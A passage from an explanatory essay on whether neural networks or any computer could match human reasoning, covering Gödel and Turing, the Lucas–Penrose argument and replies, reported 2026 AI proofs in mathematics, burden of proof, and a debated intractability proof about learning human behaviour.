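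Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency, and by some measures people are still much more efficient. Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Gradient descent also needs far more data than a person does. Chollet and Knoop have started a company, Ndea, to look for a better method. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* describes the company's original plan as a combination of deep learning and program search. By April 2026 Ndea was calling its project "Symbolic Descent" and describing it as an alternative to deep learning. If the new method learned the same tasks from much less data, that would be a good reason to use it, but it wouldn't show that neural networks can't learn them.

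## Is human mathematical reasoning beyond any computer?

Chollet is skeptical about how much networks can learn from examples, but he thinks another kind of program could do better. A different argument concludes that no program can match human mathematicians. If it is right, neural networks can't match them because they run on computers, and giving them units with discontinuous outputs wouldn't help.

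### Functions that no program computes

The claim that human mathematical reasoning is beyond any computer is much stronger than the claim about jumps. A step function on whole numbers takes one line of code, whereas the stronger claim would require people to be able to do something that no program can do.

No program can compute every function. Suppose we number all the programs that take a whole number as input. Let h(n) be 1 if program n stops when given its own number, and 0 if it runs forever. In 1936 Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no program computes h. If one did, we could write a program D that takes n, computes h(n), then runs forever if h(n) is 1 and stops if h(n) is 0. Let d be D's number. Given d, D stops exactly when h(d) is 0. But h(d) is 0 exactly when D runs forever on d, so D would stop exactly when it runs forever, which is impossible.

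Yet h is continuous, like every function on whole numbers, so continuity doesn't guarantee computability. A table of all the correct answers for the first million programs exists, and a ReLU network can represent it exactly. But no procedure finds the correct table for every size.

### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A *formal system* consists of a language of symbols, axioms, and rules of inference, all precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system with a moderate amount of arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof.

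Gödel's method turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. If the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2, we can code the formula "0 = 0" as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and recover the formula by factorising 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. We can then calculate whether one number codes a valid proof of the formula coded by another. For any such system S, he showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when no number codes a proof of G in S.

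Suppose S proved G. Some number p would then code that proof. S can carry out any particular calculation, so it could also prove that p codes a proof of G. This contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, G has no proof in S, and so G is true.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

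1. Suppose someone claims that my mathematical ability is that of a certain machine.
2. The machine follows fixed rules from fixed starting points, so the arithmetical statements it produces as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
3. S has a Gödel sentence G, which the machine can't produce.
4. I can see that G is true.
5. So I can do something the machine can't, and I am not that machine.

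Lucas offered this as a method for refuting any machine a critic might propose. If the critic adds G to the machine's axioms, the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. A single difference between people and machines is enough for Lucas's conclusion, so he didn't claim that people are better than machines in general.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book has a version about programs. Let A be a procedure that contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a program never stops. Given two numbers q and n, A stops only if program q runs forever on input n. The argument has four steps:

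1. If we give A the same number n twice, the result depends on n alone. So A used in this way is itself one of the numbered programs, say program k.
2. Now let n be k. Running A on k and k is the same as running program k on input k.
3. If this run stopped, A would have established that it never stops. A makes no mistakes, so the run doesn't stop.
4. We have just established that the run never stops, but A can't establish it, because A reports such a result by stopping.

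Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be *sound*, meaning that it never gives a false result. He also believes that consciousness arises from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics, because a brain that went beyond computation would need physical laws that also go beyond computation.

### How do we know that the system is consistent?

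The weak step in Lucas's version is the fourth, where a person sees that G is true. Gödel's proof only shows that *if* S is consistent, G is true. S can prove this conditional itself, because the proof needs only ordinary arithmetic. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that S is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the 1961 paper. Penrose's version makes the same assumption by taking A to make no mistakes.

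Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the objection harder to answer. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G. So if a person's reasoning amounts to a consistent formal system, that person can't use that reasoning to prove that it is consistent.

We have good reasons to believe that some formal systems are consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that the standard axioms for whole numbers are consistent, using a principle that goes beyond them. But a computer that starts from the axioms of set theory can also prove that the whole-number axioms are consistent, and can then prove their Gödel sentence. A person has an advantage over the machine only if the machine's system contains everything the person could use to judge that system, and nobody has shown that people know such a system to be consistent.

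Even experts misjudge whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. In 1940 Willard Van Orman Quine published a system of logic that also turned out to contain a contradiction.

Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine could end up asserting anything, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, whereas we don't believe that we live on Mars. He granted that people contradict themselves but called these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies", because we drop them when we notice them. According to the encyclopedia, however, a contradiction could lie too deep in our beliefs for us to draw conclusions from it. Lucas also suggested that we must assume our own consistency to think at all, but needing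 this assumption doesn't make it true.

Lucas's point about mistakes weakens his own second step. A machine can also withdraw its earlier statements, and the ones it finally settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system. For example, no program computes the function h, but a program can answer "0" for program n at once, then run program n and change the answer to "1" if program n stops. The first program changes its answer at most once for each n and always ends up right. While the answer is "0", though, we generally can't tell whether it is final. Putnam studied such procedures in 1965. If human mathematicians may correct themselves, the fair comparison is with a machine that may do so too, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit that machine in the way Lucas needs.

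Language models are machines of this kind. They make mistakes, contradict themselves and revise answers when someone points out an error. A language model can write that the Gödel sentence of some system is true, but, like a person, it may be unable to justify the claim that the system is consistent.

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can say so. But this hardly shows that other people have a power of insight that Lucas lacks.

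The argument also needs an idealised person. A real mathematician proves a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and a trivial program can print any finite list. To get beyond what every program can do, we have to imagine someone who lives forever with unlimited memory, and it is hard to know what such a person would accept.

### A machine that doesn't know its own program

Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that Lucas also has to know which machine he is supposed to be. We need a system's exact rules to write down its Gödel sentence. The rules of human reasoning might be so complicated that no human could ever grasp them. We could then be machines without being able to write down the sentence that we can't prove.

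Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They could certainly help write the sentence, since this is mechanical once someone has the rules, but they would still have to show that the rules are his and are consistent.

A neural network's engineers have every weight and line of code, so they could construct a Gödel sentence for the system made up of all the arithmetic the network would ever assert. But they can't tell from billions of weights whether that system is consistent. Someone with a complete printout of their own brain would be in much the same position.

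Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are questions about whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle, or both. If all of human arithmetic came from one machine that made no errors, that machine's Gödel sentence would be such a question. Gödel believed the mind does surpass every machine, but he thought the theorem established only that at least one of the two claims is true.

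### Penrose's answers

Penrose knew these objections. He agreed that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but said that they can recognise and correct them. His argument covered only statements that some computation never stops, and only those that mathematicians regard as beyond doubt. This excludes most ordinary errors, but it doesn't show that what mathematicians regard as beyond doubt is always true. Frege had also thought his axioms were safe.

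Penrose answered the suggestion that our algorithm may be unknowable by arguing that natural selection could hardly have produced it, because our ancestors needed to hunt and build shelters and had no use for an algorithm for advanced mathematics. But a general ability to reason could have evolved for everyday purposes and later turned out to work for mathematics. Language models are a rough parallel. Nobody wrote a method for advanced mathematics into them, and a simple training procedure produced programs whose methods nobody fully understands. The parallel is imperfect because the models learned from mathematics that people had already written.

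Penrose's most interesting answer is a second argument, also from 1994, which doesn't require anyone to find out which machine they are. In it, I assume that I am a machine F. Let F′ be the system of everything I can establish on that assumption. I trust my own reasoning, so, still assuming I am F, I conclude that F′ is sound and that its Gödel sentence is true. But then F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent system can do. So I am not F, whatever machine F is.

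David Chalmers replied in 1995 that a contradiction follows even without the supposition about the machine, if I am certain that my own reasoning is sound and can reason about that certainty. So even someone who isn't a machine would have to give up this certainty, and without it the second argument no longer shows that we aren't machines. As far as I can tell, Penrose's later answers don't clearly rebut this reply.

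### What AI systems proved in 2026

For decades computers did little original mathematics, which made it easier to believe that mathematicians have an ability computers lack. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that the best score had reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. The people who set these problems already know the answers, so unsolved problems are a better test.

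On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the agents took 88 hours to find it and 17 more to write and check it in Lean.

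Lean is a programming language for proofs, in which a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Readers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, but they still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. A team led by Anders Hansen, who helped prove the theorems about networks that no algorithm can find, compared OpenAI's Lean code with its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late November mathematicians still regarded the result as apparently correct but not fully vetted, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

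OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three had a sign error, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI corrected 14 more and had released about half of the results without full verification. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

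The successes also came from a much larger number of attempts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI therefore reported results, including partial solutions, on roughly 9% of them.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It released the model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is keeping this proof private while five physicists examine it, so outsiders can't yet judge it.

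### The Riemann hypothesis

The most thoroughly checked of the major results came from Anthropic. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related problem but couldn't prove the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof he had found with Claude.

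He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes his own check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the proof. A day after the announcement, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their declaration. On 25 November, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

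People have checked the proof far more thoroughly than they yet understand it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. The figure of 250,000 pages in many news reports was a joke by Alpöge, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The Clay Institute will recognise a solution only after publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

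Alpöge guided Claude towards the right approach, though he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as Mint's *Claude solves mathematical problem that remained unsolved for 160 years* reports. The proof is evidence that a program can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but it doesn't show that a program could have chosen the approach on its own.

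### What can a machine's proof refute?

These results refute claims about particular feats, such as that a computer could never make an essential contribution to a deep new theorem. They also show how quickly a claim that machines can't *yet* do something can go out of date. Only three months separated Howlett's article from Alpöge's announcement.

Lean proofs found by computers can't refute Lucas and Penrose's claim that people have non-computable insight. A simple program can list every possible Lean text in order of length and check each one. Given unlimited time, it would find every theorem that has a Lean proof, including the Riemann hypothesis if it has one. So a computer could always, in principle, find any theorem that people can prove and write in Lean. This program is useless in practice because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Claude's success shows that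 a program can find such a proof in weeks, but Lucas and Penrose never made a claim about speed.

For the same reason, no proof by a human mathematician can support them, as long as someone can write it in a formal system. Evidence for non-computable insight would have to be something else, such as people correctly answering every question about whether a program stops, however long the program. But an experiment can include only finitely many questions, and some program stores the right answers to all of them in a table. A long run of correct answers might convince us that people have an unusual power, but it couldn't prove that the power is non-computable.

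The checks on the Riemann proof also illustrate Putnam's objection in practice. To rule out flaws in Lean's own logic, the communities relied partly on two checkers that have been proven unable to accept a false proof. IT之家 quotes the qualification that this guarantee holds "relative to set theory". The human experts who certified the result took the consistency of set theory for granted, and didn't claim to see directly that their own system was consistent.

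### Are new concepts different?

A more modest claim is that machines can solve problems that people pose but can't form the concepts that make new mathematics possible. The best argument for it is that proofs are easier to judge than definitions. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so a program can search, fail and try again millions of times. But a definition is neither true nor false, and its value may become clear only decades later, through the questions it allows people to ask.

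Mathematicians used calculus, for example, for well over a century before Bernard Bolzano, Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass defined continuity in terms of tolerances and distances. Nobody could have given this task to a proof-finding program, because there was no statement to prove until someone had the concept.

A mathematician with 45 years of experience makes a similar case in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026). His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets modern MRI machines produce an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to ask the right questions first, then combine several fields and develop new mathematics. He thinks present AI systems could have helped but most likely couldn't have invented compressed sensing by themselves.

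Machine proofs can also settle a question without giving people new ideas. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says the AI proofs she has examined bury the ideas. It also reports Geordie Williamson's contrast between two of Alpöge's results with AI. The first, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (a claim about which polynomial maps can be reversed), showed mathematicians that they had been approaching the problem wrongly, and they soon understood the counterexample. The second, a great advance on Hadamard matrices (special grids of 1s and −1s), came with no indication of how it was achieved.

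But the difference between posing a problem and solving it isn't sharp. A hard problem often stays unsolved until someone invents the right concept, and the Lean communities expect the Riemann proof to contain new ideas. Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* (2026) stresses how much Riemann achieved by asking the question, but notes that computer systems already suggest conjectures, some of them original. A program could also judge definitions indirectly, for example by how much they shorten known proofs. It isn't known whether this would produce concepts as fruitful as continuity.

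The case for concepts identifies something that AI systems have not clearly done on their own, but it gives no reason to think they can't do it. A definition is a finite string of symbols, and a program can write any such string. The hard part is choosing a good one, and nobody has shown that this choice is non-computable.

### Problems that are hard for people and machines

Results about computation also limit what machines can achieve in mathematics, without giving people any special power. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) uses them to argue that AI will not make mathematics substantially easier. Its argument has three premises:

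1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and computability and complexity theory accurately measure how difficult it is.
2. By this measure, deciding whether a statement has a proof is very difficult for many systems of axioms.
3. Problems this difficult are intractable, in the sense that no computer we can build and use will decide arbitrary cases.

The second premise has strong support. For the standard axioms of arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A program can decide whether a statement has a proof up to a given length by trying every such proof, but the problem may still take very long to solve. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast the number of steps needed to search for a proof of length n must grow with n. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about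 yes-or-no questions. Most computer scientists think no method is nearly that fast in every case.

OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is less relevant here than it may seem. The hypothesis implies that the number of steps needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, n. If the hypothesis is false, a method that takes about 2^√n steps might be possible, for instance. With 10,000 unknowns, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still far too many for any computer.

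The first premise is the weaker one, because the theory measures the difficulty of arbitrary cases. Mathematicians work on problems that connect with what they already know, and these may be much easier than the worst cases. Worst-case difficulty may therefore be a poor guide to mathematical practice, just as worst-case error is a poor guide to a network's usefulness near a jump. The results of 2026 suggest that AI has already made some problems that people care about much easier to solve, although OpenAI's model produced no reportable result on about nine in ten of the problems it received.

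The limits on computers seem to apply to people too. No program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions, and no mathematician has a method for this either. For decades nobody knew whether 42 is the sum of three whole-number cubes, some of which may be negative. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in 2019, with numbers of 17 digits, after more than a million hours of computer time. If people could see such answers in a way no program could match, we might expect them to have done so in cases like this one. Turing remarked in 1950 that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits.

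## Who has to prove what?

Turing's remark is about the *burden of proof*, the duty to give reasons for a claim. If nobody meets that duty, the claim stays undecided. The idea comes from law, and philosophers who study argument have adapted it to debates without a judge.

### Claims and doubts

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote about the burden of proof from the 1980s on, treats an argument as a dialogue with rules. When one person tries to persuade another, whoever asserts something must support it if asked, while someone who only doubts it doesn't have to prove the opposite. Walton also uses a legal distinction between the burden of persuasion, which stays with one side throughout, and the burden of producing evidence, which can move back and forth. In a murder trial, the burden of proving guilt stays with the prosecution. But in many countries, a defendant who claims self-defence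 must offer some evidence of it, which the prosecution must then answer.

People who argue about machines and thought make at least three different assertions, and each needs its own support:

| Assertion | What would support it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible: no network can do this | A proof that covers every network of the kind in question | Failures of particular networks |
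| It is possible: some network can do this | A network that does it, or good reasons to think one exists | A mistake in someone's proof of impossibility |
| It is inevitable: networks will do this | Evidence that a method will succeed with the time, data and money available | A proof that a suitable network exists |

"For all we know, a network could do this" is weaker than any of these, because it means only that nobody has settled the question.

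Two old problems in mathematics show why a record of failure doesn't settle whether something is possible. For two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no general method exists. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fourth power. Nobody found a counterexample for more than two centuries, but Noam Elkies published one in 1988. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

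Wantzel's proof also refutes the saying that nobody can prove a negative. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many other impossibility theorems that bear on AI. One is Rice's theorem, which implies, for example, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "yes". So it is reasonable to ask for a proof from someone who says that networks *cannot* do something.

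Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, applies this standard to critics of language models. He sorts their arguments by whether they hold that human-level language

- can't come from any computation;
- would take too long to compute;
- is impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data;
- is beyond what the networks can represent;
- isn't a matter of computation at all.

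He also separates "is" from "may be" in the claims about computability and computing time. A claim that says "is" needs a proof, whereas "may be" expresses a conjecture or an intuition. He finds that many arguments that seem to be about what networks can represent are really about what they can learn.

Richard Whately argued in 1828 that the burden of proof does not always fall on whoever makes an assertion. He thought existing institutions and opinions deserve a presumption in their favour, so the burden falls on whoever challenges them. Both sides of this debate can claim that presumption, though in neither case is it strong enough to replace an argument. One side can point out that, for most of history, only people could reason in words, and the other that science has repeatedly explained supposedly special powers of living things in physical terms.

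### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

In 1950 Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection. Theorems by Gödel and by Turing himself show that any machine of a certain kind will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. Critics concluded that machines have a disability that people don't. Turing replied that the limits on machines had been proved, but that the claim that people have no such limits "has only been stated, without any sort of proof". He didn't claim to have proved that people do have these limits.

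He thought the objection deserved a longer answer too. When we catch a machine in a wrong answer we feel superior to it, but we often give wrong answers ourselves. And we only ever beat one machine at a time. Even if someone can outdo each machine on some question, it doesn't follow that anyone can outdo all machines at once, because another machine may answer that question correctly. (The Lucas–Penrose argument was a later attempt to supply the missing proof about people.)

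Turing also suggested why people feel sure that a machine could never fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. They have seen thousands of machines, each built for a narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Guerzhoy gives a more recent example of this kind of generalisation. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller showed that the language model GPT-2 couldn't correctly continue "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-3, a larger model of the same type released that year, could do simple sums.

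Turing applied the same standard to his own view. He predicted that machines would do well in the imitation game but admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He thought conjectures were useful in science as long as people kept them apart from proven facts.

### The brain as an existence proof

The most common argument that machines *can* think appeals to the brain. The brain is a physical system and it thinks, so at least one physical system can think. This is an existence proof, because it shows that something is possible by giving an example. But a brain isn't a computer, so the argument needs more steps to reach a conclusion about computers:

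1. Human thought is something that a physical system does.
2. A computer could simulate the relevant physics closely enough.
3. A close enough simulation could do whatever the original can do by thinking.
4. So some computer could match human thought.

The step from computers to neural networks is short, because Hwang and colleagues' theorem lets a network replace any floating-point program that eventually stops.

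Dualists such as René Descartes deny that thought is physical, and so do the Mind Matters articles that use the checkerboard argument. There is plenty of evidence against this view. Damage to particular parts of the brain removes particular abilities, such as recognising faces, and anaesthetics can stop thought altogether. This doesn't prove that the brain alone produces thought, but it puts the burden of producing evidence on the dualist.

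Penrose accepts that thought is physical but denies that a computer could simulate the physics. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites his and Lucas's arguments in its case against the view that mental processes are computations. At least mathematically, a familiar equation can have a solution that no computer can calculate. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a starting state for the wave equation that a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy, but that leads to a later state no computer can calculate that way. Their starting state is extremely irregular, and nobody has found a brain process that works like this. The equations that scientists use for neurons, such as Hodgkin and Huxley's, run on ordinary computers.

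The philosopher John Searle has a different objection. He sees no reason why simulated thinking should involve real understanding, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. This is a serious challenge to the claim that a simulation would have a mind. It matters less here, because the argument from discontinuity is about what networks can do, and a simulation can do some of the same things as the original, as when a simulated calculator gives the right sums.

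The appeal to the brain gives good reasons, though not a proof, for "possible", and anyone who says "impossible" has to explain which step fails. It doesn't support "inevitable". Simulating every molecule in a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever have, and the argument doesn't show that training on text or pictures would lead to anything similar.

### Four requirements for an in-principle argument

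To show that no system of some kind could ever match human thought, an argument has to

1. define the capacity in question clearly enough for us to tell who has it;
2. show that people have it;
3. show that no system of that kind can have it;
4. avoid ruling out brains, or things that systems of that kind already do.

The theorem that one-layer transformers can't compute parity shows how hard it is to prove that neural networks lack a capacity people have. The theorem defines the capacity exactly, covers every transformer of that kind, and has no known counterexample. But people can't judge the parity of a long string at a glance either, and both people and transformers can solve the problem by writing down a running total. So the theorem proves a limit on one kind of network, but it doesn't show a difference between networks and people.

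General intelligence is much harder to define than parity. Landgrebe and Smith count ChatGPT as narrow AI, even though it responds to questions on almost any subject, because they think general intelligence requires more than that. Others would call the same behaviour general. Until the two sides agree on what counts as general intelligence, a test result can't settle their disagreement.

We also have to hold people and machines to the same standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide. This is true, but we also know that other people have brains like ours and learned in similar ways, so we can infer a lot about what else they can do from a few good answers. We can infer less from the same answers by a model, because it may have trained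 on thousands of similar questions.

An impossibility proof can also depend on which tools it allows. Wantzel proved that a compass and an unmarked ruler aren't enough to divide every angle into three equal parts, but a method that goes back to Archimedes does it with two marks on the ruler. Letting a network write a chain of thought similarly changes the available tools.

The last requirement lets us reject an argument without finding its mistake. If the argument would also rule out something that exists, it must contain a mistake. For example, the claim that no continuous system can follow exact rules would rule out digital circuits, which do so even though their voltages change continuously.

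### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to be human

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give one of the few formal proofs in this debate. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so that some program behaves as people do, but deny that anyone could find such a program in a realistic time by learning from data. They quote Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" and argue against the claim that AI companies are bound to reach human-level AI soon.

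Their proof is about a fictional engineer called Dr. Ingenia. She can observe as many examples as she likes of a situation s and something that a person did in it, b. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A situation is a string of n bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, the behaviours that people might show in situation s form a smaller set, Bₛ. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

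Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, so A only has to beat random choice by ε(n). Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be small, but they must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

Suppose n is 100, in every situation one behaviour in five is human-like, and ε and δ are both 1/n. Then a random choice is human-like 20% of the time. Dr. Ingenia succeeds if one attempt in a hundred gives her a program that is human-like 21% of the time.

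According to van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, no *tractable* method can do even this. A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The proof is a *reduction*, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that computer scientists consider hard.

The hard problem comes from work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022, and van Rooij and colleagues call it Perfect-vs-Chance. We get samples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, a size limit k, and a promise that one of these is true:

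- some efficient program of size at most k gives the right label every time;
- no program of size at most k does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

We have to decide which case is true. This is hard even though the cases are so different, because a short rule can produce labels that look completely random, just as a coded message looks random to anyone without the key. Hirahara showed that the problem is intractable under standard assumptions, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

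Now suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. We could use it on Hirahara's problem as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times on samples of the data.
3. Test each program that M finds on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

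If a perfect program exists, M should sometimes find one that beats chance. Suppose one run in a hundred produces a program with 51% accuracy. The probability that a thousand runs all miss is then about 0.004%. With a million test samples, the measured accuracy is typically within 0.05 percentage points of the true one, so 51% is easy to tell from 50%. If no perfect program exists, no program of the allowed size can pass the test. M would therefore let us quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so M can't exist.

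Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. Van Rooij calls human-level AI "impossible" in the text ScienceBlog published under the headline *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*. The paper calls it possible in principle but infeasible, so the headline's "ever" would overstate the theorem even if the theorem applied to people.

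They also argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must prove that a tractable method exists and that they have it. The claim does need support, but a mathematical proof is too much to ask, because engineers often have good reasons to expect a project to succeed even when they can't prove it will.

### Which data does the proof use?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof is flawed because it changes the data halfway through. M was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the reduction gives it Hirahara's labelled strings, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those strings.

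The proof uses the same symbol for data from any source and data on human behaviour, so the theorem has two possible meanings. If M must succeed on data from every source, as the paper's appendix assumes, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. If M only has to succeed on human behaviour, the theorem would be about people, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved it.

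Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they look at have regular structure. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of unknowns can satisfy a list of conditions. The general problem is thought to be intractable, but it is easy when every condition involves at most two unknowns, so we have to look at a particular SAT problem to show that it is hard.

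He also checks what else the proof would rule out. The mathematics stays the same if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no tractable method can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done this well since 2012. ImageNet might still be intractable in some technical sense, so he adds a trivial example, in which a program has to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that even this is intractable.

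Predicting the next word is a similar example. Suppose the situation is the text so far, the behaviour is the next word, and only the word the writer actually chose counts as human-like. A random choice from 50,000 words is right 0.002% of the time, while a program that always answers "the" is right about 5% of the time in ordinary English. Dr. Ingenia only has to beat chance, and this program does so easily, even though it is a very poor model of a writer.

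Showing that human behaviour contains patterns that are too hard to learn may not repair the proof. Such patterns can arise because people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy considers someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the key, but neither could another person, so a learner that can't predict it hasn't failed to be human-like. And if the training data include the steps that people write down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity.

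Guerzhoy also presents inductive bias as an obstacle to any repaired proof, though not as the mistake in this one. Even if a blind search for a suitable program would take far too long, a learner whose built-in preferences suit human behaviour might find one quickly. Convolutional networks, for example, have a structure that suits photographs. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find the right bias for human-level AI, but says nobody has proved that it can't be found.

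Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour, and he agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have answered it. In another 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still cite the theorem as showing that AI systems are decoys. Unless they can show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as Hirahara's strings, the theorem doesn't settle whether machines can learn it.

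### Children and evolution

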